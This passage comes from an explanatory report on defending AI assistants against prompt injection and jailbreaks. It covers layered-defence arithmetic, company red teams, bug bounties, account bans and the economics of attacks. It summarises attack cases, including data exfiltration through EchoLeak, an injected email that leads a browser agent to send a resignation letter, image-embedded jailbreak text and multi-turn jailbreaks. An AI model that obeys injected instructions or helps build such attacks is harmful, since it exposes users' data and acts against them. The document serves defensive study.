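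Two days after Aim published its findings, Google said that this route did not apply to Gemini, which never displays external images. If so, a simple restriction protected Gemini from an attack that had bypassed Microsoft's classifier, though it blocked only that way of getting data out.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination he had already seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal data, even if each is harmless alone.

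### The arithmetic of several layers

Adding layers helps most when the layers make different mistakes. Suppose three detection models each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Independence means that an attack is no more likely to get past the second model because it got past the first.

It is rarely safe to assume that the models' errors are independent. The models may have learned from similar examples, or an attack may use a language that none of them handles well. If 5% of attacks get past every layer for such a reason, adding similar layers cannot reduce the miss rate below 5%. The table compares fully independent errors with this case, where each model still misses 10% of attacks overall and its errors on the other 95% are independent.

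| Number of layers | Attacks missed if errors are independent | Attacks missed if 5% beat every layer | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that each layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and that these errors are independent too. If the layers share weaknesses, the third stops only another quarter of a percentage point of attacks but also blocks another half a percentage point of harmless requests. A firm would do better to look for a defence that catches some of the 5% of attacks that all three layers miss.

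False alarms add up faster when an assistant works on long tasks. If three layers check each of 20 steps and together wrongly stop 1.5% of them, about 26% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. This is a good reason for Policy Guardian to suggest another method instead of always ending the task.

A firm can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only when two detection models both flag it, as a cascade does. If each model wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent, the pair would wrongly block only 0.0025% of harmless requests but would miss 19% of harmful ones.

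Combining different kinds of defence is usually more promising than adding more of the same kind. Rewording an email may fool both a classifier and the assistant, but it doesn't unblock a forbidden address or give the assistant access to another file. Several of Gemini's checks depend on models that interpret text. If those models are closely related, they may miss the same attacks, and the rules about links could then add more protection than another classifier would.

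### What happened when Google combined two layers

Shi and colleagues measured one combination of defences on Gemini, the warning with adversarial training. The table compares the success rates of TAP's best injections in the calendar test.

| Model | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Warning after the untrusted text | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Adversarial training | 94.6% |
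| Gemini 2.5 | Both | 6.2% |

If the two defences had worked independently, the expected success rate would be about 10.2% (94.6% × 10.8%). The measured rate was lower by about 20 of the 500 test conversations, which is probably too many to explain by the choice of conversations alone. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the defences interfered with each other.

The defences did not necessarily strengthen each other, however. The researchers tested the warning alone on the older model, and Gemini 2.5 might follow warnings better. Each rate also depends on the best injection found in one search, and another search might find a better one.

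The two defences weren't fully separate either, because Google had used the same kind of warning to produce the correct answers in Gemini 2.5's training data. The training therefore partly taught the model to behave as if it had been warned. An actual warning still made a very large difference, which suggests that Gemini 2.5 hadn't learned to behave this way reliably without one.

The warning accounts for most of the protection in this test, which involves only one theft in one step. The 6.2% result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that take several steps or have another aim, such as deleting files.

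### Defences that interfere with one another

Some defences make others weaker. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing combinations of machine-learning defences. The researchers surveyed 35 published defences, but only 14 had usable code for image models that produced consistent results. They tested 11 of these in more than 700 combinations, using a small model that sorts pictures into ten categories.

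The researchers compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier findings. They counted a pair as conflicting if combining the defences worsened at least one measure of performance by more than a set threshold. Eight pairs conflicted, including all six that contained a defence against adversarial examples.

Adversarial training can conflict with watermarks, which developers plant in a model so they can later prove that someone stole it. A watermark can consist of unusual answers to certain inputs. Adversarial training often suppresses these answers because it teaches the model not to react strangely to unusual inputs.

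The timing of a defence can matter too. Removing suspicious examples before adversarial training improved the results for both defences. Trying to remove a backdoor after adversarial training caused a conflict. When the researchers removed suspicious examples and added a watermark, both before training, the order of the two steps affected how well the watermark survived.

These effects are hard to predict without testing. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier method that predicted no conflict between adversarial training and backdoor removal, although experiments by the same team found one. The *Landseer* results also disagreed with previous work on three of the 15 pairs. In some of these cases, the researchers had used different versions of a defence or measured the effect on only one of the two defences.

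These percentages don't apply to assistants such as Gemini, because the study covered one small image model and included defences for privacy and ownership. But the order of defences also matters for language models. If software converts an email to base64 before a perplexity filter checks it, the filter may reject harmless emails because encoded text looks improbable. Running the filter first avoids this. A firm should therefore test each layer separately and also test the complete system, with the layers in the order it will use them.

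### Whether only fixed rules deserve trust

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison objects to products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, writing that in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Willison (2025) later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from failures may need fewer attempts.

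His alternative is to remove one part of the trifecta, and he thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. An assistant without that ability can read malicious emails without leaking the inbox. This defense doesn't depend on how clever the injection is, but it does require the firm to find and close every route by which data could leave, which Microsoft had failed to do before EchoLeak.

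Willison also concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft. A deceived assistant could delete files or make payments without sending any private information to the attacker. He therefore welcomed Meta's proposed "Agents Rule of Two", which also counts the ability to change things as a risk. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

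Some defenders of large platforms share his doubts about filters. In *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*, Nicolas Lidzborski (2026) drew on three years of securing Gemini in Google's office software. According to a summary of his talk, he called for controls built into the system's structure, including fixed rules for how it coordinates its steps, and said that defenders can't win with prompt filtering alone.

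The argument against relying only on rules is that many useful tasks need all three parts of the trifecta. Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask where her parcel is. An assistant has to read a stranger's message, look up private information and send a reply. The shop can't automate this task if a rule forbids that combination. If the rule instead requires an employee to confirm each reply, the employee still has to read it, although this may take less time than writing it.

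Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but says they won't always be. For instance, nobody has found a deterministic way to detect prompt injection. In the remaining cases, Microsoft uses probabilistic defences to make attacks harder, and asks for the user's explicit consent when those defences don't protect enough.

Willison is right that a high detection rate doesn't make it safe to give an assistant unrestricted access to an inbox and the internet. One malicious email that gets through could expose the whole inbox, and nobody can retrieve the data. But his standard is too strict for less serious harms. If the worst outcome is a poor summary that the user can check, a detector that stops 95% of attacks is worth having.

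Many tasks also allow narrower rules than a complete ban. The shop's software could look up the order from the sender's verified address, show the assistant only that order, and send the reply only to the address on the customer's account. Then an injection in her email could not reveal anything about anyone else, even if it completely deceived the assistant. It might still get the assistant to promise her a refund. The shop could prevent that by requiring approval for refunds, or it could use a detection model to look for such promises and accept that the model will occasionally miss one.

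## Security teams: finding attacks, testing defences and responding

Attackers change their methods, so a rule or model that stopped earlier attacks may miss new ones. Large firms employ security teams to find new attacks, update the defences and check that the updates work. Red teams, the people or software that attack a system on its owner's behalf, do much of the searching. Other staff handle reports from outside researchers or investigate accounts that misuse the service.

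### Google's routine for a new attack

Gavish describes how Google did this in April 2026 for Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office software. Google learns of new attacks from four sources. Human red teams simulate attacks on realistic user profiles. Automated systems generate attacks and keep altering them, which covers more cases than people could. Outside researchers report attacks for rewards, and Google invites some of them to try features before release. Staff also monitor social media, blogs and the press for published attacks.

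Staff record every attack in one catalogue. They reproduce each one, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and harm, and assign it to the people who have to fix it. A shared catalogue is useful because an attack reported in Gmail may also work in Docs, and the Docs engineers might not otherwise hear about it.

Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variants of each attack. Engineers train the defences on some of these variants and keep others for testing. Google says the new workflow increased its output of synthetic data by 75%, but this figure measures only the quantity of new examples, not how varied they are.

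Google's quickest response is to change the fixed rules. A central policy engine holds Gemini's rules on links, user confirmations and which tools it may use in sequence. Engineers can edit these rules to block a particular attack, for example by matching a pattern in its text. They also retrain the detection models on the new variants and rewrite the instructions for defences that use a general language model. Google uses the same material to train Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions.

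The rule comes first because attackers may already be using the attack, and it protects users while engineers work on slower fixes. Changing a setting requires no new training data, and a narrow rule affects few legitimate requests, so engineers have less to check before they switch it on. But an attacker may get past a narrow rule by rewording the text. A retrained detection model should catch more of the variants but takes longer to check, and a new version of Gemini takes longest.

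Google measures the effect of a new defence by simulating attacks on several Workspace apps with and without it, using the same test files both times. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed without a new detection model and 10 succeed with it. The model has stopped 30 attacks that would have got past every other layer. Testing the model alone wouldn't show this, because many of the attacks it catches might have failed anyway.

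Google doesn't publish the success rates from these simulations. The variants that engineers keep for testing may also closely resemble the ones they used for training, so a defence with a high score could recognise this family of attacks but might still miss a new technique. Engineers could make the test harder by keeping every variant of one technique out of the training data. They also need to test the updated defence with attacks developed against it, as the tests of Gemini 2.5 showed.

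### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team only looks for weaknesses, and the people who build each product have to fix them. Testers therefore don't have to judge their own work, but their findings don't protect users until the product team acts on them.

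A security team starts each operation with the harm the system could cause and works back to the ways an attacker might bring it about. The same language model deserves more attention when it summarises patients' medical records than when it helps people write stories. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model that can't read base64 won't follow instructions written in it, so testing for that would waste time.

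Like Apruzzese and colleagues, the team found that simple techniques often work as well as attacks that compute gradients, and sometimes better. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions appeared as text in an image. Its safety training had protected typed input much better than image input.

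Other weaknesses appear only when testers attack the whole system. In one operation, the team got an assistant to reveal some of its internal functions, used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a program that ran them, and then used that program to extract private user data. In another case, the weakness was an outdated software component in a video-processing application, not the AI model. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach Microsoft's internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

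Microsoft eventually had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that rewrites prompts, runs automated attacks such as TAP and scores the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the tool also helps testers estimate how often an attack works. People still choose the targets and plan the more complicated attacks. They also judge many of the results, because language models can recognise hate speech fairly well but are less reliable at assessing answers about medicine or weapons.

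A fix can create a new weakness, so one round of testing isn't enough. Microsoft repeatedly attacked its Phi-3 models and changed them to make them safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle and don't expect it to end. However, they think prompt injections will eventually become much less of a problem, as some older kinds of software flaw have.

Many red teams have narrower skills than Microsoft's. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) discusses a review of 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming ordinary computer systems. None of the papers on ordinary systems described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning for conventional weaknesses. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that one team should test for both kinds of weakness. Some people object that AI fails so differently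 from other software that established security procedures would get in the way. The researchers reply that attackers use whichever kind of weakness is easiest to exploit, which fits Microsoft's experience with the video application.

They also suggest a way to record weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove. A team can list prompt injection as a class of vulnerability and each specific attack as a separate entry. It can then mark one attack as fixed without implying that prompt injection is solved.

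### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. A malicious web page or email could make the agent act in the user's name. To find such attacks, OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its prompt injections succeeded.

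The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Seeing the agent's reasoning is much more informative than learning only that an attempt failed. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model has an advantage over real attackers.

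In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Some of the attacks the system found led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports.

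OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company can respond to attacks by real criminals in the same way. It doesn't say how often its own attacks succeeded before and after the update. The demonstration shows that the automated attacker can find serious weaknesses, but not how many remain.

Fortune (2025) reported in October, soon after Atlas became available, that several social media users had already shown working prompt injections against it. OpenAI said at the time that it was building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Two months later, it still described prompt injection as a problem unlikely ever to be fully solved.

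### Paying outsiders to find attacks

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a weakness. It gives a firm access to people with more varied ideas than its own staff, and the firm pays only for results. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the company awarded more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, across all its products. An AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or somewhat under $6,000 per report.

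heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* puts the rewards for AI vulnerabilities at $890,000, about 5% of the $17.1 million total. It attributes $390,000 of that to a separate AI programme that Google started in October 2025, whereas TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $15,000 for a way to steal sensitive data through its main AI products, and up to $10,000 if the product is less important.

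In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for reports of harmful behaviour by its agents, including indirect prompt injections that leak a user's data. Tom Quinn reports on the news site DIGIT that the highest reward is $7,500, compared with $100,000 in OpenAI's programme for conventional security flaws. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify, but OpenAI occasionally runs jailbreak competitions on particular dangers. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five forbidden biology questions.

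Anthropic has a standing programme to find universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, partly to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks. A jailbreak that works without raising an alarm exposes a weakness in both the classifiers and the monitoring. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says the company also accepts reports of publicly posted universal jailbreaks for biological threats.

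| Firm | What the bounty pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Theft of sensitive data through a main AI product | $15,000 |
| OpenAI | Harmful behaviour by its agents, including prompt injection | $7,500 |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on biology, April to June 2026 | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak in the later rounds of its classifier tests | $35,000 |

The rules of a bounty affect what people find. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that could do great harm. If an injection works 5% of the time and 10,000 people's assistants read it, about 500 people become victims. OpenAI's biology competition promised the full prize only to the first winner, which may discourage anyone who expects others to be quicker.

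The size of the prize isn't a good measure of how hard the task is either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $25,000, but required answers to ten questions. The 2026 task had fewer questions, but the questions and the product had changed, so it wasn't necessarily easier.

A bounty that attracts few successful reports is also hard to interpret. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI accepts or why. The post suggests that robust systems are the most likely explanation for low payments, but adds that too few people may be looking, or that the company may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. A firm could settle much of this by publishing how many people took part, how long they spent and why it rejected reports.

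### Acting against accounts

When a user keeps trying to misuse a model, the firm can act against the account as well as the individual message. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Safeguards team does both. Detection models check for several kinds of misuse during a conversation. If one detects a likely violation, such as an attempt to generate spam, software can add instructions that steer Claude away from helping or, in a few cases, stop Claude from answering. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and can warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

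Patterns matter because a single alarm is often false, and because they can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together. One political comment written by Claude may look harmless, but hundreds from the same account, arguing the same point under different names, suggest a propaganda campaign.

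Other members of the team study the most serious misuse. They compare sudden increases in an account's activity with normal use, check their findings against outside information, and watch the forums and messaging services where attackers talk. Anthropic publishes some of the results in threat reports. Other firms can use these to look for the same methods on their own platforms, although attackers can read the reports too.

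A ban only works if the attacker can't easily come back, so Anthropic also tries to block fraudulent new accounts. OpenAI pays researchers who find ways to evade its bans or make an account look more trustworthy than it is.

Bans are much less useful against indirect prompt injection. Someone who sends a malicious email may have no account with the AI provider, and the attack appears in the victim's account. A firm that also runs an email service can block the sender. Other firms have to rely on blocking the attack itself, and must take care not to punish the user whose assistant read the email.

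Little is public about how many people do this work. The Microsoft paper has 26 authors, which gives a rough idea of scale, but some may not belong to the red team, and some of its members may not be listed. Anthropic lists the kinds of expertise on its Safeguards team, from policy to engineering, but not the team's size or the number of accounts it closes.

Firms don't reveal much about their response times either. Google says that changing a rule is faster than retraining a model, and OpenAI calls its process rapid, but neither gives a figure in hours or days. Microsoft took five months to repair EchoLeak, but that was unusually slow, so it isn't a good estimate of the normal time.

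### How many tries the attacker gets

After blocking an attack, a firm can easily show that the same attack no longer works, but this is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the reported attack success rates in most of the original tests were near zero.

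The number of tries matters as well. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The table applies the same formula to 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest success rates per attempt in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues.

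| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that each try is independent, which isn't true of real attacks. If someone sends an identical message 100 times, every try may fail for the same reason, and the overall chance of success could stay close to 0.1%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do far better than these figures. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every try, reaching 10% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

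Attackers can usually repeat an attack that has worked once, as with the best injection against Gemini 2.0. One method may therefore work nearly every time even when the average success rate over many attempts is low. People also share their methods, so an attacker's first try may use one that somebody else found after many attempts.

The firm can also make later tries harder. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account would have only about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban, however many tries they planned. With ten accounts, the chance would rise to about 18%, which is why the checks on new accounts matter so much.

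Nobody can reliably calculate an attack's success rate over 100 tries from its rate for a single try. Developers should therefore measure both and give the results in the safety report they publish with a model, often called a system card. They should also state whether the attacker could see the results of earlier tries and change the attack, and whether success means breaking one test case or finding a method that works on most of them.

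### Attacks spread over several messages

Many safety tests send a model one prompt and judge one answer, but a real attacker can respond to a refusal, rephrase the request or break it into smaller parts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over several prompts on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which makes networking and security products.

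They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, a total of 30,090. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, which span several messages, in 1,456 conversations. In some, they asked the model to play a role. In others, they reframed a request that it had refused or gradually became more demanding. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows seven of the models.

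| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally robust in the single-turn test, but the multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn success rate on Grok by about half, so a firm should test a model with the settings it will use.

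Amazon's three Nova models, two of which are in the table, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. This is odd if the tests differed only in the number of messages, because a multi-turn attacker could always begin with the prompt that works on its own. The tests probably differed in other ways, such as the content or difficulty of the requests. If so, those differences may also explain part of the gaps for the other models. Conley and Chang compare the results but don't claim to have isolated the cause.

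The small differences in the table may not mean much either. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. The success rates are also per attack. Conversations contained almost five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher.

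*APort Vault* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, gives another reason for caution. At its middle difficulty levels, one category of attack succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. These successes all came from one technique, which used forged receipts. The other categories showed little or no advantage for multi-turn attacks, so an overall average would have made a problem with one technique look like a general weakness. Cisco's results seem to depend less on one method, since each of its five groups of multi-turn attacks succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, averaged over the 15 models.

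Cisco tested the models without the filters and other protections that surround them in finished products, and it deliberately included difficult prompts. Its figures therefore don't show how often the same attacks would work on ordinary users' accounts. Cisco argues that protection has to come from outside the model, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a product for that purpose, which it says the findings help to inform. The argument is reasonable, and other evidence on layered defences supports it, but buyers should want someone without a commercial interest to repeat the measurements.

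### Firms that test themselves

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from the firms that built them. These firms choose the attacks, decide what counts as a success and can withhold disappointing results. Feffer and Sinha (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the term red-teaming covers many different activities. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

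A firm's own testers can read the model's private reasoning, attack a product before its release and work directly with the engineers who will fix it. Outsiders usually see only the finished product and may lose their accounts for attacking it. Internal teams are probably more productive at finding weaknesses, and their reports of failures are believable because a firm has little reason to invent them. One example is Anthropic's disclosure that outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for one of its systems.

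A firm's claim that its product resists attack needs more support, and some comes from outside testing. Aim Security found EchoLeak without Microsoft's help. Dziemian and colleagues, through a contest, and Cisco, using its own attacks, each compared models from several developers. Anthropic also works with government bodies and private companies when testing whether a model could help people cause serious harm with cyberattacks or weapons.

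This testing is uneven. Aim and Cisco both sell security products. A public contest measures what volunteers can do with the access they get, and the firm that pays a bounty decides what is in scope. Cisco's study left out the product filters, and outsiders who attack a finished product often can't tell which layer stopped them. An outside team could learn much more if a firm let it attack the complete system, switch off each defence to see what it contributes, and publish the results even when they embarrass the firm.

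## Why raising the cost of attack is worthwhile when some attacks succeed

None of the defences described so far stops every attack, and testers keep finding ways through, but a firm can still have good reason to pay for them. Many people who attack large platforms want to make money, and they give up when each success costs more than it brings in. A defence can therefore end an attack by making successes rare or expensive, even if it can't block every attempt.

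Ehghaghi and colleagues make this argument for language models. They start from the "work factor", an older computer security term for the amount of computation needed to break a system. In principle, anyone can break most ciphers by trying every key, but a good cipher has too many keys for this to be practical. The researchers conclude that a model's defenders should aim to make attacks difficult enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

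The comparison with ciphers is limited because no attacker can afford to try every key of a modern cipher, whereas manipulating a language model usually takes some hours of work or some dollars. Who the attacker is and what success is worth to them therefore matter much more for language models.

### The cost of a success over repeated tries

Consider an attacker who makes many separate tries, such as a spammer who keeps changing the wording of a message. Let c be the cost of one try and p the chance that it succeeds. The attacker also needs accounts, each of which costs a and lasts for m tries before the platform bans it. On average, a success takes 1/p tries. Each try costs c and uses up one m-th of an account, so the expected cost of a success is

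(c + a/m) / p

*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that run over several messages, uses the same calculation but leaves out the accounts. It divides the average amount spent on an attack by the success rate, then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. A ratio of 10 means the defence has made each success ten times as expensive.

The table shows some invented cases in which every try costs one cent.

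| Chance of success per try | Price of an account | Tries before a ban | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Free | No bans | $0.02 |
| 0.001 | Free | No bans | $10 |
| 0.001 | $1 | 10 | $110 |
| 0.001 | $1 | 2 | $510 |
| 0.001 | $0.10 | 10 | $20 |
| 0.001 | $0.10 | 1 | $110 |

A criminal who earns $5 from each success would make a good profit in the first case and lose money in all the others. The filter in the second case still lets through one message in a thousand, but the $5 from that message doesn't cover the cost of the other 999.

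In the third case, accounts make up $100 of the $110, so the platform would gain more from banning accounts sooner than from making each message more expensive to send. Bans add less to the attacker's cost when accounts are cheap. If an account costs ten cents instead of a dollar, the platform has to ban it after a single try to keep the cost at $110. But most alarms about rare attacks are false, so a platform that banned everyone after one alarm would lose many innocent users.

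This formula, like the earlier one for repeated tries, treats every try as equally likely to succeed, so it overstates the cost for an attacker who learns from failures.

### When one attack works on many people

Many attacks are expensive to develop and almost free to repeat. Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 developing an injection that earns an average of half a cent per message after sending costs. The attacker breaks even after a million messages. If the platform blocks the injection after 200,000, the attacker has earned $1,000 and lost $4,000 overall, even though the attack worked on some recipients.

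Responding quickly therefore matters as much as having a strong defence. At 100,000 messages an hour, this attacker breaks even after ten hours. If the platform takes 20 hours to respond, the attacker loses money only if the injection cost more than $10,000 to develop. Halving the response time does as much to prevent a profit as doubling the development cost, so the quick rule changes in Google's routine are very useful.

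A fast response helps much less when an attack is cheap to develop. An injection that costs $10 pays for itself after 2,000 messages. At the same rate, those take little more than a minute, and no security team responds that quickly. A platform therefore has to make attacks expensive to develop before responding quickly can make them unprofitable.

The attacker may also be able to replace a blocked attack for much less than the original cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reworked publicly known jailbreak techniques before testing them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks. If rewording the injection costs $500, the new version breaks even after 100,000 messages, and the attacker makes a $500 profit if the platform again needs 200,000 messages to respond.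 This is a good reason to train defences on many variants of each attack, as Google does.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many protect themselves badly. They argued that someone who attacks a million people has to pay for every attempt, so the attack must be profitable on average. They were responding to a common assumption among security specialists that an attacker will find the weakest point in any defence.

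An attack that is easy against one person can lose money when tried on everyone. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The same reasoning explains why Shi and colleagues worry most about injections that work in many inboxes, since these need no research on each victim. The searches of public web pages found mostly pranks and stock phrases, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't prove that effort or expense deterred anyone. Assistants that can make payments are still new, and criminals may not have caught up.

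The argument also depends on attackers not knowing in advance whom to attack. Someone who knows that a particular inbox contains merger plans may target it even if attacking the average inbox would be unprofitable.

### What it costs to develop an attack

Shi and colleagues developed their injection for less than $10, but they targeted a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against injection. The public version had additional guardrails. The researchers also assumed that nothing would limit or monitor the attacker's queries.

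Monitoring could make the search for a working attack harder, since even the efficient methods sent the model hundreds or thousands of queries. But bans alone would add little to the attacker's costs. TAP's best email injection took 2,700 queries. If the platform banned each account after 100 queries, the attacker would need 27 accounts, which would cost $2.70 at ten cents each.

Adversarial training did not consistently lengthen the search for an injection either. From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, the number of queries needed for the best actor-critic injection rose from 540 to 1,560 for email but fell from 16,740 to 12,480 for the calendar. The main benefit was that each injection worked on fewer people.

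With the warning added, TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 6.2%. Suppose an attacker spends $100 on an injection like this, ten times the original price, and it reaches 1,000 assistants. The attacker would steal about 62 passport numbers for $1.61 each, a price unlikely to deter a thief.

Other layers of defense can change this result. Suppose the attacker sends the injection by email at one cent a message, and a spam filter stops 99.9% of the copies. Reaching 1,000 assistants then takes a million messages and costs $10,000, so each stolen number costs about $163. A real filter would probably stop fewer copies, because a new injection may look less like spam than ordinary junk mail. The example still shows how an imperfect filter and an imperfectly trained model can together make an attack about a hundred times as expensive.

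Google also says its layers of defense raise the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect or need more resources. It doesn't estimate how much the layers add to the cost of an attack.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a more direct measure of the cost of attack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For each, an Institute expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about the misuse of biology. This took ten minutes for the first model, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new method. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to more than $700.

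The Institute attributes such progress to additional layers of defence, including monitoring systems like Anthropic's, and expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement was uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some other recent systems, and the Institute saw much less progress outside biology. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

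The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the Institute's red team later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour figure was for a different subject, so the two figures don't show that attacks came to take less time. The article also says the team used software to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. Working hours don't include the cost of running such software, though it is probably small compared with an expert's pay.

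FAR.AI's report estimates attack costs in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
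|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. It is a statistical lower bound for someone who searches this way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, so an attacker who used them might pay less.

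About 6% of random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those that experts chose. Based on the random search, testing a combination costs roughly $4, so an expert could expect to find a jailbreak for about $5 plus the value of their own time.

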